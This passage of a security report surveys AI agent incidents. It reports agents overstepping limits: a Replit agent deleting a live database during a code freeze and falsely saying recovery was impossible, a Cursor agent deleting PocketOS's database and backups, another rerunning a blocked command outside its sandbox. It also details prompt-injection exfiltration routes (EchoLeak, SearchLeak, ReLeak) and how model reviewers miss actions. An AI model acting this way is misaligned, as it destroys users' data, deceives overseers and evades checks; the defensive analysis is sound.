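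Anthropic could write such a precise rule because it runs both the sandbox and the server. A developer who approves another company's server often can't tell a legitimate upload from a theft. It may be easier to keep valuable things out of the sandbox. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* describes a firewall that adds credentials to approved requests as they leave the sandbox, so the code inside never holds them. This protects the credentials but not the data the code has to process.

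Other filters have had simpler gaps. VPN Central warns that the "sandbox mode" of Amazon's service does not block all outbound traffic, and that domain name (DNS) lookups could carry data out. Vercel applies its list of approved domains to these lookups as well. GitLab (2026) notes that in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, an agent reached the internet through a flaw in an approved package server.

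Anthropic concludes that developers should be wary of components they build themselves, because in its experience widely used hypervisors and containers held while its own egress filter failed. The Cowork report, which came about two months later, complicates that conclusion. The hypervisor held in that case too, but the agent became root through a flaw in Linux, which is also very widely used.

### Browsers built into coding tools

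Many coding tools now include a web browser, which the agent uses to preview websites it is building or read documentation. People expect a browser to isolate web pages from the rest of the computer. A page in an ordinary browser can't read files on the visitor's disk, and a rule called the same-origin policy stops one website from reading another's data.

On 29 October 2026, Forever Security published flaws in the built-in browsers of five AI tools. KIberblick's *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026), an article on a German news site, traces all of them to the tools giving their browsers abilities that an ordinary browser would never give a web page. The table shows what a malicious page could do and how the vendors had responded by the next day.

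| Tool | What a page could do | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Read files across the user's computer and send them out | No reply to the researchers; OpenAI told a news site, The Register, that it was working on a fix |
| VS Code | The same | Microsoft rejected the report and made no fix |
| Claude Desktop | The same | Anthropic rejected the report, then accepted a matching one from another company; it has not said whether it has fixed the flaw |
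| Cursor | Give the agent instructions, which could lead it to install software | Fixed on 1 October, with no advisory |
| GitHub Copilot | Show the user and the agent a false web address | Fixed on 13 October, before the researchers had reported it |

The first three flaws affected pages opened from a file on the user's own computer. VS Code and Claude Desktop tried to confine such pages to the project folder, but the check didn't cover everything a page could run. A user might open a malicious page without much thought, because the assistant itself could offer the link while setting up a project from the internet. Zorz (2026) also reported in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* that Codex and VS Code were unpatched on the day of publication. KIberblick found no fix in the release notes of their latest versions.

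In Cursor's case, a sandbox blocked the installation, but the agent ran the command again without the sandbox. The user had to press Enter once, and the researchers found that the outcome depended on the model. A sandbox that the agent can leave by repeating a command is closer to a default setting than to confinement in Lampson's sense. Anthropic acknowledges a similar weakness in Claude Code, where a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to sandbox it. A persuasive injection or a tired user can lead that process to run a command unsandboxed.

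KIberblick points out that Forever Security sells monitoring for agents, so its report is partly advertising, but other research supports the general concern. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) examined browsers that an agent operates for the user and found that, without proper isolation, an attacker could use the agent to reach any data or service open to the browser. The article recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. It doesn't name the products because the vendors declined to coordinate publication with the researchers.

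### Which boundary did the vendor promise?

Vendors and researchers usually agree about what the software did. They disagree about whether the product was ever supposed to prevent it.

Anthropic's strongest case concerns Cowork for Windows. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) reports the security company Armadin's finding that an attacker could run commands as root in Cowork's virtual machine and remove its network limits. Anthropic replied that this was not a security issue, because the attacker would already need to be running code on the user's computer. That is reasonable, since the sandbox is meant to protect the computer from the agent, and someone who can already run programs on the computer can generally read the user's files without using Cowork. The virtual machine might still help such an attacker hide, because security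 software can't inspect it. Businesses have good reason to worry about that, but preventing it is separate from containing the agent.

The same argument doesn't work for the Mac. Accomplish AI's researchers began inside the sandbox. They connected one folder and sent the agent a short message, and it reached files elsewhere on the computer without a permission prompt. Anyone who connects a single folder is likely to believe that the agent can't reach the others, and Anthropic had described the first version of Cowork that way. It is hard to see what the virtual machine was for if not to keep the agent away from those files. Closing the report as "informative" therefore seems too lenient, even though the move to the cloud has since protected most new sessions.

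Microsoft and Google treated the user's decision to trust a project as the security boundary. Microsoft rejected the VS Code report on the grounds that Workspace Trust, which asks whether the user trusts a folder, already guards against hostile projects. Google lowered the severity of at least one of the Antigravity reports for a similar reason, since an attack would require the developer to trust a malicious project. This reasoning has some merit, because programmers routinely run code from projects they have downloaded, and a safer built-in browser won't protect them if they run that code outside a sandbox.

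But the question about trust covers too much. A developer who agrees to let a project run its own tests has not obviously agreed to let a page in it read every private key on the computer. The answer also goes out of date, because the agent may read a stranger's text an hour later and change files in the trusted folder. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about relying on a remembered permission applies here. According to The Next Web, Pillar replied to Google that trusting a poisoned project is an everyday risk of using these agents.

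Anthropic's handling of the Claude Desktop flaw suggests that even a single company can struggle to place the boundary. Anthropic rejected Forever Security's 23 July report of the flaw but accepted as valid a matching report that Noma Security submitted on 24 July.

Vendors could settle some of these arguments in advance by documenting what their sandboxes are meant to separate. In *How we contain Claude across products*, a blog entry about Anthropic's article of the same name, Willison (2026) complains that sandbox products rarely have thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. Willison praises Anthropic's article as an exception. Cohen and colleagues suggest questions for such documentation, including what the agent can write, which programs outside the sandbox act on those files, and which services on the computer the agent can reach. The answers would need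 to specify the product version, since Anthropic's assurance that nothing else on the computer was visible applied to a version of Cowork that it had already redesigned.

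## What happens when a model's output is used unchecked?

A sandbox limits code while it runs, but most of what a model writes never runs as code. A chat window displays it, a database treats it as a query, or another program reads it and relies on it. Any of these uses can cause harm if nothing checks the output first. Such a check is called an output guardrail.

*LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, an entry in the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) list of security risks, covers products that pass a model's output to other software without enough checking. OWASP compares this to giving users indirect access to extra functions, because whoever writes the prompt can control the output. A stranger whose email or web page the model reads may have the same control, so the output deserves no more trust than the least trustworthy text in the model's context. Auth0's developer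 guide *Trusting AI Output?* similarly recommends treating the model as an interpreter of untrusted user input.

Web programmers learned long ago to distrust whatever visitors type into a form. A model's output is easier to trust by mistake, perhaps because the developer chose the model and its output usually looks reasonable.

### Web pages and chat windows

A browser reads certain characters in a page as markup, or instructions to show a heading, load a picture or run a script. The usual precaution is escaping, which replaces those characters with codes that the browser displays as ordinary text. Suppose a programming tutor built on a model writes a sample web page containing a short script. If the tutor's site doesn't escape the sample, the student's browser runs the script as part of that site instead of displaying it.

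A script that only prints a greeting does little harm, but one that the model wrote because of a stranger's text could read whatever the site shows that student and act under the student's login. This is cross-site scripting, which OWASP lists as one result of improper output handling.

Chat products can't escape everything because people like formatted replies. Models usually write the formatting in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold type, links and images, and the product converts it to markup. Bold type is safe to allow, but links and remote images are riskier because they contain addresses, which can carry data. When a browser loads an image, it sends the image's full address to the server that holds it. If the model has written a customer's name into that address, the server's owner receives the name. A link sends nothing until somebody clicks it, but an image can send data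 as soon as the reply appears.

Developers can remove links and images from replies or allow only approved ones. Many sites restrict images with a content security policy, which lists the domains the browser may load them from.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an early leak of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. In February 2024 a researcher found that a phishing email could get Copilot to collect sensitive information from the user's inbox and hide it in a link in the reply. If the user clicked the link, the data leaked. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon Q for Business could also leak data, so Amazon stopped it from rendering links. Users lose useful links too, but the product doesn't have to tell good links from bad ones.

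### Databases

Parameterised queries, which largely solved SQL injection on websites, also work for AI tools if the developer writes the query and the model supplies only a value, such as a customer's name. If the developer pastes that value into the text of the query instead, SQL injection becomes possible again. Auth0 lists SQL injection among the old flaws that unchecked model output has brought back.

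Many tools have the model write the entire query so that an employee can ask in plain English which customers are late with payments. Parameterised queries don't help much here because the model writes the whole command, as it does with PALChain.

A developer can have a program parse each query the model writes and pass it to the database only if it is a single read from approved tables. This would block a query that deletes records or opens the payroll table, but not one that reads the wrong customer's invoices, because invoices are in an approved table. To prevent that, the developer has to limit what the tool's database account can read.

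### Other models and services

An accounts program might use a model to read a supplier's bill and return the supplier's name, the date and the amount. The conventional check is schema validation, which compares the output with a description of the expected fields and the values each may hold. It would reject output with a missing date, or with an amount given as "about forty pounds". It would also reject output with an extra field marking the bill as approved, which a program without this check might act on.

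Schema validation can't confirm that the amount matches the bill. If the model reads £1,400 as £14,000, the output still has the correct format. To catch the error, the program would have to compare the figure with something the model didn't write, such as the original order.

*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) uses the term "trust inheritance" for when one component accepts another's output without an independent check. Schwarz tested commercial models and grouped the risks into 41 patterns. In several, a model inferred an intention from indirect cues and then treated it as authorised. The tests used only text, and Schwarz did not run the output or connect it to tools. The results are therefore evidence of how models behave, but they can't show how often real products are harmed.

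Schwarz recommends labelling each piece of text with its origin and checking again before an inference becomes a plan, a tool call or a stored memory. If one model summarises a stranger's email and a second model receives only the summary, the second model's input doesn't show a stranger's influence unless it is labelled. Storing the summary can delay the harm, since a product may reuse saved text without checking it again.

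In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario list ten risks, including forged messages between agents and false signals that spread through automated pipelines. They say the risks "are not theoretical", but they name examples for only six, and these two are not among them. Public evidence is much stronger for leaks through chat windows.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found they could extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). The employee only had to use Copilot for ordinary work afterwards, and did not need to open the email or click on anything.

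*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account of the flaw in Copilot. Copilot could search an employee's mailbox, OneDrive, Office files and Teams chats, and the organisation's internal SharePoint sites. When the employee asked a question, Copilot retrieved whatever seemed relevant and added it to the model's context, so an outsider's email could end up next to internal documents. Anything in the context could leak, including the earlier conversation.

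In *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public material, Reddy and Gujral (2025) note that Copilot could not send emails on its own. Instructions in the outsider's email led Copilot to include in its reply an image whose address contained confidential data, and the employee's browser sent that address out when it tried to load the image. The employee would have seen something like a broken picture. An approval step for outgoing messages would not have helped, since Copilot never tried to send one.

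Microsoft had several defences against this. A classifier checked incoming text for prompt injection, but it let the email through because it read like a request to its human recipient. Another defence removed external links and images from Copilot's replies, but it missed some of the ways to write them in Markdown.

The last obstacle was the content security policy, which limited images to about thirty approved domains, most of them Microsoft's own. One of these domains hosted a Teams service that fetches content from other addresses. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the outsider's server. Vercel's firewall had a similar weakness.

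Microsoft did have checks on Copilot's replies, but two defences meant to stop this kind of leak both had gaps. Copilot also normally named its sources, which might have alerted the employee, but the researchers got it to leave out the malicious email. Ravia adds that, as far as Aim knows, no administrator could have prevented the attack by changing a setting.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) describes an AI command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker "disclose information over a network", and lists Microsoft's severity score of 9.3 out of 10 (critical). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the US National Vulnerability Database gave the flaw 7.5 (high).

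GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) marks the flaw as affecting only a hosted service, so Microsoft could fix it on its own servers and customers had nothing to install. Microsoft made the fix in May 2025, the month before it published the advisory. It reported no known attacks on customers. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now also strips some links and embedded images from outside content before the model reads it.

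"Command injection" refers to the trigger, the way the outsider influenced Copilot. By the test for a root cause, the chat window was also at fault. If it had blocked images from addresses the model had written, the injection could still have worked, but no data would have left unless the employee clicked a link.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone "weaponized" prompt injection to take data from a production system. That wording is a little strong for a demonstration by researchers. The 2024 Copilot flaw had already shown that an email could lead to a leak, and EchoLeak's main advance was that it worked without a click from the user.

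Reddy and Gujral also estimate which defences would have worked, based on reasoning rather than experiments. They expect that strict limits on where images come from would have stopped the automatic leak, but that labelling untrusted text or scanning outbound data for secrets would not have. This seems right, but another of their estimates is odd. They expect a check that allows only approved formatting to fail against automatic images, yet elsewhere they say such a check drops any images the developer hasn't allowed.

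They also suggest a signed image proxy. The product's server approves an image and adds a code, made with a secret key, to its address. The proxy refuses any address without a valid code, and a model can't produce one for the addresses it writes.

### More leaks from Copilot in 2026

Bing, Microsoft's search engine, was also on the list of approved image domains that Ravia published in 2025. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes another Copilot flaw, which let attackers extract data through Bing. When the victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address, Copilot's search page treated text within the link as instructions. Copilot could then search the victim's emails, calendar and files, and put what it found in the address of an image.

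Microsoft had a guardrail that made the browser show any markup in a reply as plain text. But the browser displayed the reply as it arrived, and the guardrail took effect only once the reply was complete. By then, The Next Web explains, the browser had already sent the request for the image. The content security policy allowed the request because it went to Bing, whose image search fetches pictures from other addresses.

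The image policy had the same gap as in EchoLeak, with Bing instead of Teams. The plain-text guardrail was a sound idea, but Microsoft applied it too late. Varonis recommends checking output as the browser renders it, and reviewing lists of approved domains for any that will fetch an address a user supplies. Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, and rated it critical, although The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored it only 6.5, while the National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5.

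On 3 December 2026, the security company Cato Networks, which had bought Aim Security, published three more ways to get data out of Copilot. In *ReLeak*, Simonovich (2026) describes all three as zero-click attacks that begin with an email. In *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, Faisal (2026) explains how they differ.

One again used an image and Bing. Cato reported its findings to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August, so a route through Bing still existed at least six weeks after Varonis had publicly described one. Microsoft closed it on 15 November.

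In another attack, Copilot could create a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file with confidential data in a link's address, and Microsoft's background software sent the data out when it processed the file. A rule about images in the chat window would not have applied, because the address was in a file and no browser had to display it. The missing check was similar to the one missing in EchoLeak, but Copilot needed it in a second place. Microsoft fixed this flaw on 11 November. The remaining attack got past the network limits on Copilot's code sandbox, so it was a failure of containment.

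Faisal quotes Cato's verdict that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products for AI, so it has an interest in saying so, and it says it knows of no customers who were affected. But its complaint about the image policy is hard to dispute, because researchers had found data leaving through approved Microsoft services three times in under two years. Microsoft could repair each faulty service or remove it from the approved list, but refusing all images from addresses the model writes would also protect against faulty services that nobody has found yet.

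### Checks on form and filters on content

Escaping, parameterised queries, schema validation and limits on links all check the form of the output, using features that a program can determine exactly, such as whether a reply contains an image or whether an amount is a number. A content filter is meant to assess what the text means or what its author wants, usually with a classifier or a second model. It lets some harmful text through and blocks some harmless text.

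Ravia considers it inherently hard, though not impossible, for Copilot's classifier to recognise an email like the one in EchoLeak, because the email's instructions could easily be meant for the person receiving it. Good examples for training such classifiers are also scarce. Microsoft could have made the classifier stricter, but it might then have blocked an auditor's genuine request for documents, which may look much the same. If that kept happening, users would be frustrated and someone would probably ask for the filter to be relaxed.

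An exact check can still enforce the wrong rule, as Copilot's link filter did when it missed some of the ways to write a link. But once engineers know about such a gap, they can close it for every message, however an attacker words it. When a classifier misses an email, its developers can train it on similar ones, but the next attacker can still try a different wording.

Even a much better filter couldn't replace escaping, because the danger comes from what the next program does with the text, and judging the text's meaning doesn't change that. The programming tutor's sample script is a good answer to the student's question, so a filter that judges meaning should let it through, and the browser would then run it. If the filter blocked the script to be safe, the student wouldn't get the lesson. Escaping lets the student read the script without the browser running it, whatever the person who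 prompted it intended.

Filters are more useful when the problem is the meaning of the output. Reddy and Gujral suggest scanning output for passwords, access tokens and personal details. Some access tokens follow a fixed pattern, so a program can find them almost as reliably as it finds an image, but the price a furniture firm pays for timber has no such pattern. A rule about format would not have stopped the bookkeeper's assistant from accepting the merchant's new prices either, because the reply was a few polite sentences with no links. To catch it, a filter would have needed access to the prices the firm had agreed to pay.

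## What happens when an AI tool can act without a check?

In the version of the bookkeeper's story with no approval step, the firm accepted a price rise because the harness sent whatever the model wrote. An action guardrail is a check, limit or approval that applies before a tool call takes effect. Without one, according to OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output leads to a damaging action, whether an attacker or the model's own mistake caused the output. OWASP attributes this to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy.

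### Functions, permissions and autonomy

Excessive functionality means the tool can do things its task doesn't require. Suppose a developer wants an agent to read documents and installs a ready-made connector that can also edit and delete them. The model can now call the delete function, although nobody intended the agent to delete anything. A function that runs any shell command is an extreme case. If the agent only needs to save a file, OWASP recommends giving it a function that does only that.

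A function has excessive permissions when it has more authority in another system than it needs. A connector for looking up products might log in to the database with an account that can also change and delete records. If the developer gives it a read-only account, the database will reject a deletion whatever the model writes.

Excessive autonomy means that the tool can take high-impact actions without approval, such as deleting a user's documents without asking for confirmation.

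OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises email and receives a message telling it to forward sensitive mail to a stranger. A connector with no send function would prevent this, as would a read-only login or a rule that the user must press "send". The first two are better here because they don't depend on the user's attention, but they wouldn't suit the bookkeeper's assistant, which has to send email.

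### A code freeze that was only an instruction

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a platform whose AI agent writes software from plain-language descriptions. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change, and despite instructions not to proceed without human approval.

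According to SaaStr, the agent had already changed code during freezes despite eleven warnings in capital letters. The freeze was only text in the model's context, not a setting. The model was likely to follow it, but nothing would stop the harness from carrying out a tool call that violated it. To enforce a freeze on the database, someone would have had to revoke the agent's write access. SaaStr complains that Replit's design made it impossible to enforce a true code freeze.

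Developers often write rules of this kind. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, examined 481 public instruction files for Claude Code and checked whether the product had a built-in control that could enforce each security rule. Only about 4–16% of the rules had one, depending on how closely the control had to match. For instance, a developer can block a named command, but no built-in control can recognise every secret in a log. The method missed about a third of the rules, so the percentages apply only to those it found. Yan also notes that the file doesn't show developers which rules the product will enforce.

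When Lemkin questioned the agent, it produced an apology that said it had panicked. It also wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it. The apology is weak evidence about the cause, because a model's explanation of its behaviour is also generated text. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite the case as their example of "rogue agents", a category that covers misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. That label draws attention away from a simpler fault. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit used one database for previews, testing and the live app, so even an accidental error during testing could destroy live data.

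Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. Replit also improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but not change anything. According to Replit's documentation, the agent now works on the development database and, for most apps, can view production data only through a read-only copy. This separation would have protected Lemkin's live records. It doesn't enforce a code freeze, and SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce one.

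Lemkin played down the damage, according to heise online. The records were real, but the app was a demonstration, and he estimated that he had lost around 100 hours of work.

### The planted instruction in Amazon Q

In the same month, an intruder put an instruction to delete users' files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that runs as a VS Code extension. One failure let the instruction into the product, and another would have let the product act on it.

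The text got in through Amazon's build process, without any model misreading anything. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the build system's access token for GitHub, the site that hosts the extension's source code, had broader permissions than it should have had. The intruder used the token to add code to the project, and Amazon's process automatically included it in version 1.84.0. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) dates the intruder's first submission to 13 July and the release to 17 July.

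The second failure was that the assistant could have acted on the instruction without asking the developer. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025) says that the planted code ran when the extension started and was designed to call the assistant's command-line tool. Koi, a security company, found that the code would have started the tool with every action approved in advance and no confirmation prompts. The assistant could then have used the developer's files and cloud credentials.

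A syntax error made the call fail, and AWS concluded that the code changed nothing in any customer's environment. The company replaced the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite the case as an example of agents using legitimate tools destructively, but no agent received the instruction. The extension had more than 964,000 installations in total, but that figure does not measure how many people ran the bad version.

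A compulsory confirmation prompt would have stopped this call, but it would have been a limited defence because code inside an extension already runs with the developer's permissions and can do damage without the assistant. A token with narrower permissions would have kept the code out of the release.

### One call to delete a database and its backups

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using a Cursor agent powered by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent used a powerful access token to delete the production database and its backups with a single command. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database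 and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), records a 30-hour outage.

Crane reported that the token, which the agent found in an unrelated file, was meant for managing web domains but could also delete storage at Railway, the company that hosted the database. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that he also criticized Railway for accepting the deletion without confirmation and for keeping backups on the same storage volume as the live data. As a result, a single request deleted both the data and its backups.

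This incident involved all three parts of excessive agency. The agent could call a deletion function it didn't need, the token worked outside the test environment, and nothing delayed an irreversible step. Crane adds that the agent, when asked to explain itself, listed the safety rules it had broken, so those rules were evidently no more effective than Lemkin's instructions in capital letters.

Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway also extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours, which would give customers time to notice a mistake like this one.

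### How approval prompts work, and why they weaken

With an approval prompt, the harness shows the user a tool call before running it, and the user allows or refuses it. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, Claude Code could originally read files freely but had to ask before changing anything or running most commands. Products usually let users avoid repeated prompts. OpenAI's Codex, for example, lets users approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session.

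Many approval prompts are about harmless commands, so people stop reading them carefully, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. The figure had risen to 97% by August 2026, when the company published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a careful user would also approve most routine commands. But users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to a plan than to a single command. Some of those rejections were probably about the plan's quality, not its safety.

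In a coding study that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone who could lose a real database. Anthropic was also using the study to justify replacing the prompts. Neither point easily explains why testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, although those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

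One remedy is to ask users for permission less often. Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. Users then see mostly requests to cross the sandbox's boundary, which are more likely to matter.

### Reviewers that are also models

Another remedy is to have a second model check the agent's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, the harness allows read-only tools and edits inside the project folder, which the user can normally undo. It sends almost everything else to a classifier, a separate model that makes a quick decision on each action and reasons at more length about any it initially flags. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

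The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. Anthropic removes both so that neither a stranger's text nor the agent's own justification can lead the classifier to approve something. The drawback is that the classifier may lack information about where the agent got the name of a file or job it is trying to delete.

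OpenAI's reviewer for Codex considers only requests to act outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, using it changes who reviews those requests but not the sandbox's limits. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found another way to continue four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

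Both companies have published error rates. Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees. It missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. In a later test it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study of paid testers. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions in a synthetic test, and 99.3% of prompt injections that aimed to steal data or run hostile code. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers still found ways to mislead the reviewer, and that it shouldn't be treated as a guarantee of security.

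When Anthropic's classifier missed a dangerous action, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness independently in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave software maintenance tasks to Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba, and recorded which actions the products' reviewers approved. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say whose. The correct answer was to allow deletion of only the user's own files, but the reviewer let the agent delete another person's.

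The three reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions. They also blocked permitted actions, and the researchers found no significant evidence that the reviewers could tell the two apart. A stronger reviewer model didn't consistently help. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that made the action wrong wasn't in the request or in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues therefore added a sentence to each request stating the limits, such as whose files the agent was allowed to delete, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

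| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Out-of-scope actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The reviewers' decisions also vary from run to run. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions the first time and 16 of the same 24 when it judged the original requests again.

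The vendors' figures may still be right, because the tests used different actions and no reviewer can apply a rule that nobody has told it. The researchers took the added sentences from the same answer key they used to mark the decisions, so few real users would state their limits so exactly. Still, people do give agents vague requests, and a cautious reviewer could respond by asking whose files the user means. Clear limits helped the agents as well as the reviewers. When Yang and colleagues reran the maintenance tasks with the limits stated, none of the three agents attempted an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

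### Limits that don't need a judgement

If a user can state a limit exactly, ordinary software can often enforce it. The simplest way is to issue separate credentials for testing and production. A test token that production systems reject would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, however the model interpreted its task. The web version of Claude Code keeps the real GitHub credential outside the sandbox, much as Vercel's firewall does. It adds the credential only after checking, among other things, that the agent is pushing to the permitted branch.

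An allow list names the actions that may run without approval, and it works best when each entry is narrow. A rule that allows every Python script allows almost anything, so auto mode ignores such rules. Even commands that seem harmless can be unsafe to run without approval. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) describes prompt injection flaws in two of its coding tools, which could run search and display commands on a malicious file without human confirmation.

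Rate limits cap how many actions an agent can take in a given period, and spending limits cap how much money it can spend. OWASP classes rate limits as a way to reduce damage, not prevent it, because they give people time to notice that something is wrong. They help most when the damage takes many actions. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's allegation about Claude Code, and a limit on deletions per minute could have interrupted a loss like that after a few files. A rate limit would not have helped PocketOS, which lost everything in one call.

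In a dry run, the tool lists what it would change without changing it. The bookkeeper who asked her assistant to remove duplicate invoices could have seen genuine invoices on the list. She would have been much less likely to notice the error in the script itself.

Making actions reversible protects people who approve the wrong thing. A system can hold deleted data for a couple of days, as Railway does, or save a version before each change. The agent must not be able to delete these saved copies. Some actions, such as sending an email or paying a supplier, are hard to reverse, so it makes sense to reserve approval prompts for those.

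### The cost in speed

One objection is that every check slows the work, and that people turn off the ones that annoy them. Trębacz and colleagues argue that friction can reduce security, because frustrated users switch to an unsandboxed mode or write rules that allow far too much. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. The Frontier Model Forum says a person cannot practically review every output when several agents work in parallel.

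Anthropic also says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, though this may be because the keenest users adopted it first. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November 2026.

The objection is convincing for frequent prompts, but less so for a read-only account or a delayed deletion, which hardly slow anyone down until something goes wrong. Such limits can still be inconvenient. In the Replit forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a user who understood the reasons for separate databases found them "a little annoying" and asked how to go back. Another user suggested pointing the live app at the development database, which would restore the arrangement that led to Lemkin's data loss.

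Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production systems. That is sensible, but it works only if people know when a task is high-stakes. Crane's agent was doing routine work in a test environment, and he had no reason to think it could reach production.

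## How does giving an AI tool too much data create a vulnerability?

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used an access token it had found in a file unrelated to its task. Developers often restrict reading less than writing or deleting because reading a file changes nothing. But anything a tool reads can later appear in a reply, an email or a tool call.

AI tools and the companies that run them overexpose data in four main ways. A workplace assistant may have access to everything its user can open. A connector may hold a credential that gives access to more data than the task requires. A service may fail to keep one customer's data separate from another's. Or a company may leave its AI service's own database open to the internet, so outsiders can read it without using the tool.

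### Measuring excess access

A tool's excess access is the set of documents that it can read but its task does not require.

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to compare the terms of some supplier contracts. The task needs only 12 of the 200,000 documents the assistant can read. The other 199,988, or 99.994%, are excess.

A tool can have far too much access and still lack something it needs, so subtracting one total from the other doesn't always give the right excess. It does here only because the assistant can read all 12 contracts. If two of them were in a folder it couldn't open, the excess would be 199,990 and the comparison would be incomplete.

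Now suppose an administrator limits the assistant to the purchasing department's site, which holds 300 documents, including all 12 contracts. The excess falls to 288, and an injected instruction or a mistake by the model can expose at most 300 documents. Even with no excess, the assistant could still leak the 12 contracts. The number of exposed documents is a poor guide to the harm, though, since one file of passwords may matter more than thousands of old meeting notes. Mailboxes are especially sensitive because other services send login codes to them. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) lists such codes among the data that attackers could have stolen through that flaw.

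### Assistants that inherit their user's access

*A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) explains that Microsoft 365 Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to view. Without this rule, the assistant might give junior staff the chief executive's files. But the rule relies on the permissions being right, and in large organisations they often aren't. John mentions sites shared with the whole company, public links, and group access that nobody has reviewed in years. Microsoft calls this oversharing one of the most common risks of deploying Copilot.

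Oversharing did less damage when employees had to find the files themselves. A person who opened one document a minute, eight hours a day, would need about 417 working days to get through 200,000 of them, but an assistant can search them all to answer a single question. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, recalls that before Copilot, permissions were "an unmanaged jungle" and security depended on obscurity. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, tells John that companies had assumed the effort of searching would deter curious employees, but agents don't get tired or frustrated.

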